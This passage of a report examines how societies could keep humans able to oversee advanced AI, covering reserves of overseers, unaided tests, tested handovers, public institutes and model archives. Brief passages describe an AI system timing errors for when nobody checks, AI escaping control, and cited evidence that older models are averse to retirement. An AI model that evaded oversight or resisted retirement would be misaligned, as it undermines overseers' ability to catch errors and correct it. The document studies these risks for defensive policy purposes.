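Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thinks the profession's rewards could cause the damage much sooner. At a meeting OpenAI held in August 2026, he described a scenario in which mathematical progress stalls even though AI has become better at mathematics than any person. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) calls this a story about existing trends, not a prediction.

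Mathematicians' careers depend on papers and theorems, which AI can now produce with little human effort. A mathematician can turn out several short, correct papers a day by asking an agent to choose a conjecture, prove it and check the work. Nobody reads most of these papers, not even their authors, so nobody gains expertise from them. A model can also reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas, which makes it risky to talk about unfinished work. Several colleagues told Litt they had stopped doing so. In Henrich's model, this kind of secrecy can be enough to make a hard skill decline.

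Litt also shows that people now post fewer questions and answers on MathOverflow, a site where research mathematicians help one another. The decline began before AI became useful, because people moved to other sites, but he attributes much of the fall since early 2025 to AI. The decline resembles Stack Overflow's and has the same weakness as evidence, since people may be learning elsewhere.

A month later, Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, argued that the profession should aim to produce good mathematics, people who understand it, and good mathematicians. Proving theorems had been a convenient way to measure all three. He would keep seminars and chance conversations, but he considers it absurd to try to save the current journal system. He also advises against rewarding whatever AI currently does badly, such as building theories or asking questions, because models improve faster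 than universities can change their rules.

Mathematicians' main collective statement on AI is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which grew out of a 2025 workshop at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands. Dated 2 June, it is endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. It calls on mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and to remain responsible for the correctness, originality and interpretation of their results. It also questions AI companies' motives. According to The Next Web, the declaration argues that formal proofs attract these companies because computers can check them, which gives models endless feedback for training.

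Disclosing the use of AI is useful, but it does not show how much an author understands. In September 2026 a journal asked either Hadari or Koberda for an opinion on a paper, and he came to suspect that AI had written all of it. The paper disclosed the use of AI, but too vaguely for him to tell what the author had done. Koberda concludes that, even with disclosure, readers can no longer infer from a good paper that its author is capable.

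He would change doctoral training instead. He distinguishes premature offloading, in which students give a machine the work that would have made them competent, from productive offloading, in which the machine removes drudgery without weakening the judgement a person needs. Students would alternate between an independent mode, without AI, and an augmented mode, in which they could use it aggressively. A thesis would still contain new mathematics, but would also explain how the problem arose, which approaches failed, what machines did and how the student checked it. At the defence, examiners would change an assumption and ask what breaks, or ask the candidate to reconstruct part of the argument.

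These are sensible tests of understanding, and they are harder to pass than a written thesis with work that isn't the student's own. Koberda acknowledges oral exams can penalize people for their personality, language or disability. He also warns that replacing theorem counts with "taste" could make it easier for powerful professors to favour their own students. Independent work would probably need supervision too, because many people in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies used AI despite the ban. Koberda says finding the right balance will require evidence, and nobody has yet compared doctoral students trained in the two modes with other students.

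Even deciding which kind of offloading has taken place can be difficult. Hadari and Koberda used ChatGPT to develop and refine ideas for their essay, as did the postdoctoral researcher who wrote Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026). The researcher fears that brilliant results will pile up while fewer people are able or willing to understand them.

Other proposals overlap with Koberda's. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want departments to judge candidates by sustained conversation, talks and mentoring, and rely less on papers. Koberda and Kontorovich (2026), in *The Dialectical Theorem*, suspect that no one can become a capable mathematician without struggling with hard problems.

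Mathematicians disagree more about AI itself. In *Slow Maths* (2026), Isabelle Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, compares using AI to doping and blames the race to publish. Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, is more optimistic about how mathematicians can work with AI. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) objects to asking what will happen to mathematics, because the question implies that mathematicians are spectators when they could decide what they want.

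The disagreement most relevant to oversight is over whether people will still be needed to check AI's work. Koberda argues that AI can easily produce a subtly wrong argument that takes years of training to diagnose. Litt expects human checking to lose value as models become more reliable, and doubts that people will be needed even to check that a formal statement matches the informal one. He mentions, however, that some formal versions already differ from the original text in ways readers might miss. If Litt is right, the case for training mathematicians will rest mainly on the value of understanding, and much less on the need to catch mistakes.

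Nearly all of this writing dates from June to December 2026, and much of it comes from established mathematicians who felt strongly enough to publish an essay. It is good evidence of what they fear and propose, but nobody has measured whether mathematicians now understand less than they used to. Students who started their degrees with AI tools have not yet finished them.

### How far AI research runs itself

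OpenAI's November 2026 post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reports how well the company's own agents did on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of these tasks without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

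These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over to agents, so they do not measure the share of OpenAI's research that agents do. Researchers may have become better at choosing suitable tasks, which would exaggerate the improvement, or they may have started handing over harder ones, which would hide some of it. The estimates also come from OpenAI and span only seven months.

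The high score for monitoring matters because monitoring a training run is a form of oversight and probably one of the ways new researchers learn what a failing run looks like. Under Ide's model, automating such work could slow the spread of expertise even if OpenAI hired as many juniors as before. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, before most students who began a doctorate in 2026 will finish.

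AI researchers start with less understanding than mathematicians do, because even a model's makers do not fully understand it. Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a trained model. In a December 2026 update on his team's priorities, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers want, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts, so developers cannot rely on training to carry over to situations it did not cover.

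Two statements from 2025 give some idea of how much researchers could understand about how AI models work. Researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps by which a model reaches an answer, and reported that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Late that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on narrower, practical problems. Both statements are old for this field, and the models have changed since.

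Mathematicians could state the Riemann hypothesis exactly and have a program such as Lean check a proof of it. AI researchers would need more than better tools to check a general-purpose model's behavior this way, because nobody has stated exactly what it would mean for such a model to behave well. People still have to decide what counts as a problem and recognize it when it appears.

### Who has the expertise

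Most of the people and equipment for AI research are in companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of the largest AI models built by industry rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. They also found that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020.

Later figures show that the concentration has persisted. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributed nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry. In a 2025 study of AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of total performance had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, although their data covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. According to the 2024 edition of the Stanford report,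 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022, and 20% went into academia.

The cost of using agents may widen the gap. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. That comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, so a university group of ten would have to spend $6 million a year to work the same way. OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price for its own models.

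Outsiders also lack information. Academic researchers run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the computing power used to train the company's models had typically been too high. Outside experts learned of this basic error about some of the world's leading models because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

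The same companies have stronger unreleased models, including the one that wrote the October manuscripts. Mathematicians could study its proofs but not the model. Outsiders had everything they needed to check the Riemann proof within a day, because Alpöge had published all the code and the checking programs were public. A regulator who doubts a company's account of how its model behaves usually has to ask the company for access.

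## Proposals for keeping people able to oversee AI

Proposals for preserving human oversight of AI differ mainly in whether they would place competent people in a national reserve, inside the organisations that use AI, in each new team that takes over a system, or in public bodies that AI companies do not control. A separate approach is to keep old AI models so that people can study them later. Public institutes and model archives already exist, but the other ideas have mostly not been put into practice, so the best evidence on how they would work comes from nuclear plants, aviation and the weapons laboratories.

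### A reserve of people

*Position*, the 2026 paper that introduced the term supersession, proposes a Strategic Human Capacity Reserve. Its purpose is strategic resilience, the "ability of a human society to maintain power over critical systems" as AI advances. The paper presents the reserve as a research topic and calls for more study of the threats it should prepare for, how to measure the skills, and the policies that would maintain it.

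Who belongs in a reserve of human experts depends on the threat it is meant for. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) warns that containing an AI system that has escaped human control could mean restricting or shutting down critical infrastructure, and that societies should prepare to survive the harm this would cause. A reserve for that emergency would consist largely of people who can run a power grid or a hospital pharmacy without the AI they normally use. A reserve in case an automated checker stops working would need reviewers who can find errors in that checker's field.

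*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* also mentions errors timed to coincide with an interruption. An attacker, or an AI system that can tell when nobody is checking, could introduce errors when people are least prepared to catch them. The organisation with the best checker would then be the most exposed, because in the paper's illustration it catches the fewest errors when its checker first fails.

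There is no agreed way to measure such a reserve. *The generative paradox* suggests tracking how many people can work independently, where they are, how well organisations recover when automation fails, and how many apprentices finish their training. Simple headcounts can mislead, as Gan and Gan show with peer review at ICLR, a large AI conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 59.8% and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach decisions, grew by only 31.9%, so each had 14.1 submissions to handle instead of 11.6. A government that counted everyone with an AI qualification could overlook a similar shortage.

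The reserve formula described earlier gives a rough estimate of how many overseers a country should start with. Suppose it needs 20 qualified overseers for one critical system, loses 10% of them a year and takes four years to train a replacement. It has to start with 20/0.9³, or 27.4, rounded up to 28. If the checker failed and training began that day, about 25 would remain after one year, 23 after two and 20 after three. The first trainees would qualify a year later. The table shows how the starting number changes with other assumptions.

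| Loss per year | Two years to train | Four years | Eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22 | 24 | 29 |
| 10% | 23 | 28 | 42 |
| 20% | 25 | 40 | 96 |

The calculation fits reviewers who leave better than reviewers who stay but lose their skills, because 28 reviewers who have all lost the same skill may all miss the same error. It also leaves out the staffing needed before the failure. Because nobody knows when the failure will come, the country would have to keep the reserve at 28, which takes about three newly qualified people a year and eleven in training at any time. A group of 20 needs only two a year and eight in training, and with that intake it could get through the failure without extra staff if the training continued. The eight additional people therefore protect against losing the checker and the training together, which might happen if the trainees were learning with the same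 AI system.

Governments would probably have to pay most of the cost of a reserve of people trained to oversee AI, since companies gain little from maintaining skills they hope never to use. The closest precedent is the Stockpile Responsiveness Program, through which Congress requires the American weapons laboratories to exercise design skills they rarely need. Reservists who had other jobs and met twice a year would lack the secure employer, regular experiments and archive of test results that weapons scientists have. Early experiments on instrument flying suggest that the reservists' memory for procedures would fade within months.

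A reserve would also be easy to cut from a budget after a long period without a failure. The United States has plans for an AI talent reserve, and an earlier one stalled, according to the Washington Examiner's *Will Trump’s AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?* Even a successful one might not serve this purpose, because people recruited for their skill with AI may not be able to work without it.

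### Practice and tests for overseers

Most overseers will work for the organisations that use AI, and the European Union's AI Act already regulates some of those organisations. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

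Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how these people are to stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could manage without part of the system. For example, a bank might assign an experienced loan officer to oversee an AI system. She may be fully competent at first, but three years later she may not have assessed a single application by herself since taking the role. The Act sets no minimum amount of practice and requires no unaided test, while the American rules for reactor operators specify both.

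The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that Article 14 and Article 4, which requires AI literacy, both assume that the relationship between human and machine abilities is stable. It proposes that the law require overseers to show they can override the system, and that organisations give their staff structured practice without it. It cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors in about 55% of cases even though the information they needed was in front of them. Making overseers aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough, because research that Gan and Gan cite found that even experts are prone to it and that neither training nor instructions had prevented it.

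Gan and Gan suggest adapting three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a period of supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors staff must be able to catch, not only on hours of checking.

The test would use cases in which examiners have planted known errors. Its score, d′, comes from a standard formula:

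d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who catches half the errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound work scores 1.645, while one who catches 70% but wrongly flags 20% scores about 1.37. Reviewers therefore cannot raise their scores just by rejecting more work.

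In Gan and Gan's model, the squared scores of separate sources of evidence add up. Their intermediate organisation scores 1.645 without its checker and 2.993 with it. The squares are 2.71 and 8.96, so the checker contributes 6.25. To catch 90% of errors unaided, the staff would need a score of 2.926, which requires about 3.4 times their current trained skill. Examiners can also test the checker alone on the same cases. If it scores well but adds little to what people achieve, those people may be ignoring its evidence or deferring to it. If its score falls from one test to the next, the checker has begun to fail, even if no one has reported an outage.

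Employers would bear most of the cost of such a rule, and those with the least liability have the most reason to resist it. In the model, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm pays extra to meet a 50% detection requirement, whichever checker it uses. With the strongest checker, its extra cost is nearly twice that of a fully liable organisation. A regulator would therefore have to enforce the rule. When buying AI services, a government could also favour suppliers that train juniors and pass unaided tests.

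Practising without AI may also harm the public, since doctors may miss growths that it would have caught. Practice on recorded or simulated cases avoids this risk. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, describe a "parallel learning workflow" in which an AI repairs a fault at once, and an engineer later reconstructs it and tries out repairs in a copy of the system. They acknowledge that managers could postpone the learning indefinitely, and that the exercises go out of date as the system changes.

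The evidence supports having a practice floor more strongly than it supports any particular number. The pilot studies link recent practice to skill but do not show how much is enough. The 20% and 40% floors that Park and colleagues simulated depend on rates of forgetting that nobody has measured in the relevant professions. Staff may also break the rule, as some of Shen and Tamkin's participants did. A supervised, unaided test is harder to evade than a practice log, so a regulator unsure where to set the floor could begin with the test and raise the required practice for groups that fail.

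### Testing the team that takes over

Overseers also leave, and the nuclear waste programmes found that information is especially at risk when one organisation hands a project to another. Most handovers consist of documents and a few meetings. Zhu and colleagues propose a tested handover, in which the receiving team must show what it understands before anyone relies on it. It must find and combine the relevant expertise, explain what the system is for, apply what it has learned and identify unresolved problems. The old team records any gaps in the new team's understanding and fills them while it is still available. The organisation repeats the test when people leave or its assumptions about the system change.

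Staff leaving a team that monitors an AI model could give their replacements recordings of past incidents with the explanations removed, and plant a few new faults. The replacements would diagnose both without help. Examiners could then change one assumption, as Koberda proposes for doctoral students, and ask which safeguards would stop working. A test like this at the Hungarian waste plant would probably have shown early on that nobody could tell where the figures in the files came from.

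The method would suit AI's rapid changes if organisations also used it when a new model arrived. A key information file for a repository can stay valid for decades, but the equivalent for an AI model may need replacing within a year. Zhu and colleagues recommend recording which version of a system people have understood, so that a team can't rely indefinitely on its understanding of an older one.

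The main cost to the employer is paying two teams to do one job during the handover. If teams change every five years and overlap for three months, this adds 5% to staff costs (3/60). A tight schedule would put pressure on managers to approve a weak team. In Zhu and colleagues' proposal, checking a team's understanding informs the decision to transfer responsibility but doesn't authorise the transfer, so someone with the power to delay it has to act on the result. During the refurbishment of the B61 bomb, reviewers recommended a delay for more tests, but the responsible agency went ahead.

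There is little evidence that tested handover works. Zhu and colleagues examined their approach on two hypothetical cases and did not measure anyone's understanding. The commercial products they cite, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, pass a customer's conversation history from an AI agent to a human but do not test whether that person has understood it. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a team can repeat what it heard without understanding much. But a failed test would reveal a problem while the people who could fix it were still there, which is better than discovering it when a licence comes up for renewal.

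### Expertise outside the companies

Even the best overseers inside a company are judging their own employer's systems. Outsiders need comparable skills to check their conclusions. The World Economic Forum article says the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates, and attributes this to a shortage of knowledge elsewhere rather than a conspiracy. The article also calls for more people who can explain to elected politicians what a model does.

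Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the largest attempts to build this expertise in government. It opened in 2023 and had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. That December it reported having tested over 30 leading models in two years. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though these included lawyers and policy specialists. The British institute has relied largely on developers agreeing to let it test models before release. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. This access is of little use unless the experts know what to ask for and can interpret what they receive.

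Public institutes also need money for AI tools. At list prices, the AI that OpenAI's median researcher uses would cost $600,000 a year, so an institute with 100 researchers using as much would need $60 million a year for AI alone. Governments could fund this through taxes or by charging AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the businesses it regulates, and the Dutch water boards have long levied their own taxes. Income that doesn't depend on an annual vote makes it easier to promise young specialists a career, but the fees need to be set in law so that companies can't threaten to withdraw them.

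Waiting until the expertise is urgently needed would be risky because overseers take time to train. If training takes four years, a government that starts in December 2026 will have its first overseers in late 2030, more than two years after OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, describes one of its papers on how governments could lose their chance to regulate AI by delaying. The paper recommends steps they can take now to keep that chance.

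Universities have the best record of training successors over centuries, and because they publish, many learners can study the same good work. In Henrich's model, this can determine whether a hard skill grows or declines. But most new AI PhDs go into industry, and academics cannot inspect the internals of the strongest models. Secondments of a year or two, with company researchers working at a public institute and public staff working at companies, would transfer some tacit knowledge. They would also create conflicts of interest, so the institute would need some senior staff with no prospect of returning to the companies they examine.

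### Keeping old models

Outside experts also need access to the models they study, but AI companies regularly withdraw older ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that a deprecated model still works but has a retirement date. After that date, requests to the model fail, so outside researchers can no longer use it.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of every model it had released, and of models it used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retirement and keep a report. In early 2026 it kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after the model's official retirement.

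Storage costs very little. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The weak point is the phrase "as long as the company exists". Anthropic went public in November 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*), and few publicly traded companies last even half a century. This doesn't predict how long one unusually large company will last, but it is a good reason to keep a second copy somewhere else. Nobody could simply publish the weights of a dangerous model, so the second copy would have to go to a secure public archive.

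Preserved models could help train overseers. Young weapon designers learn by studying old tests whose results are known, and trainee overseers could similarly look for faults in an old model that experts have already examined thoroughly. Researchers who discover a new kind of misbehaviour could also check older models to find out when it first appeared. The engineers who relearned how to make Fogbank could compare their new material with the original in old warheads, and an archive of models would provide similar samples.

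Model weights are especially unhelpful records because they do not show why the developers chose one training method over another, which attempts failed or what the safety tests found. An archive therefore needs documents covering these things too. Archivists could choose them as the waste programmes choose their essential records, by imagining what later people will want to do. Running an old model also takes compatible software, suitable chips and people who know how to use both. Even a complete archive would not fully explain the model's behaviour, because its makers never had a full explanation. Without people who can run new experiments on it, a preserved model is about as useful as the Rocky Flats notebooks would be to someone who had never worked with plutonium. A public laboratory that regularly ran old models and taught with them would cost far more than storage, but it would keep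 the archive usable and train people to use it.

Some people also want to preserve models out of concern for how AI systems are treated. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) presents evidence that many older Claude models are averse to being retired, and argues that retiring them is disrespectful and may harm later models. If companies kept old models in service for this reason, outsiders would also find those models easier to study.

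### AI as the custodian

In *AGI and Lock-In*, first published in 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can, could preserve detailed values and goals for millions of years or more. Their argument challenges the assumption behind all these proposals that knowledge has to survive in people. Human institutions drift because their members die and successors interpret the founders' words differently. Digital minds can be copied exactly and stored in many places, and comparing the copies reveals any errors. If a dispute arose about an old instruction, the institution could restart an early copy of a mind and ask it what the instruction meant.

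The argument about the stability of institutions also applies to expertise. A stored AI system could explain and teach the knowledge it records, and unlike a human expert it would always be available. Students preparing for an American graduate school test have already gained as much from AI tutoring as from human tutors. If AI could teach any skill on demand, there would be much less reason to pay people to keep practising it.

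The case for relying on AI to preserve and teach knowledge is strong for many kinds of knowledge. A civilisation with reliable AI would be very unlikely to lose the recipe for Fogbank, for example. The case is weaker for the skill of overseeing AI. People would be learning to judge AI systems from an AI system, and a fault in it could leave every pupil with the same blind spot. They might also need the skill because the AI had been lost or was no longer trusted. Using several separately developed AI teachers would help only if they did not share the same fault, and they might share it because the companies that build them use similar methods and data.

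Learning also takes time, even with an excellent teacher. If AI halved the training in the earlier example from four years to two, the country would need to start with 23 overseers instead of 28. That would help, but the country would still have to maintain a reserve. The tests used so far cover skills that people already know how to assess, but an overseer's judgement may take years to form and is much harder to test.

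While human experts are still available, researchers could test how well AI teaches a skill. AI would train novices with no expert present, and experts would then test the novices on planted errors. If the novices did as well as people with ordinary training, organisations could safely keep fewer people in reserve for that skill. Repeating the experiment every few years would show whether this remained true.

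### When people cannot follow the work

A more basic objection is that AI may make human checkers obsolete. The World Economic Forum article cites GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which human specialists score about 65%. A leading model scored 39% when the test came out in 2023, and the best now scores about 94%. If AI overtakes specialists in every field, another AI will be a better checker than any person, and somebody who overrules the machine will usually be wrong. Paying for human practice would then serve no practical purpose.

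Overseers do not have to match an AI system's abilities, but they do need to recognise a specified kind of error or know when to stop the system. Tools such as Lean can sometimes make that possible even when nobody follows the whole argument. Testing reviewers unaided can show where they are no longer able to do this. If trained reviewers catch no more planted errors than untrained people, their practice no longer protects anyone, and the money would be better spent on independent automated checks or tighter limits on what the system may do.

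Change may also be gradual enough for people to take on new roles. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that it is right to treat AI as a "normal technology" unless there is a discontinuity. A sudden jump in AI's ability would leave no time to train people for the new roles.

Zhu and colleagues argue that human understanding would be worth preserving even if human checking became useless, because people would still have to decide what they want AI to do, which risks to accept and who should answer for the results. A town council choosing between more energy and less damage to the landscape, for example, needs to understand the consequences but not every calculation behind them. This argument overlaps with the case mathematicians have made for epistemic stewardship. It would support a different programme, with broad public education and fewer specialists in finding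 errors, and it does not justify practice floors where tests show them to be futile.

In November 2026, AI leaders argued about whether people should keep making these decisions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, much as people should drive less once self-driving cars are safer. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will. He opposes letting AI govern society but thinks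 it should often be free to complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug, and he accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is reasonable but may not hold by itself, because people who hand over enough tasks may no longer understand the systems they are supposed to govern.

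### What the upkeep is worth

Maintaining a useful skill can cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose the eight extra overseers in the earlier example cost $300,000 each per year, or $2.4 million in total. If the chance of a failure that needs them is 1% a year, they are worth the money only if they would prevent at least $240 million of harm when it happens. If the chance is 0.1% a year, they would have to prevent at least $2.4 billion. A reserve of overseers could easily pay for itself on a national power grid but never would for checking expense claims.

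Gan and Gan note that an organisation may need few or no people in reserve if it can rely on a second automated checker, delay its decisions or suspend the service until help arrives. They reject any general case for giving people as much of the work as possible. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) concludes that training can make people more resilient in general, but that causal evidence from work with AI is still emerging.

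An organisation can also keep too little human skill because it underestimates the risk of a rare failure. Its own history seldom shows how likely such a failure is, and a long period without one lowers the estimate while skills are fading. A fixed standard, such as being able to catch half the errors without the checker, does not depend on that estimate. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* describes the savings from replacing people as a kind of debt, because the organisation gets the money now and loses an ability it may need later. That loss may harm customers, patients or taxpayers who never shared in the savings, so the organisation should not decide alone how much skill to keep.
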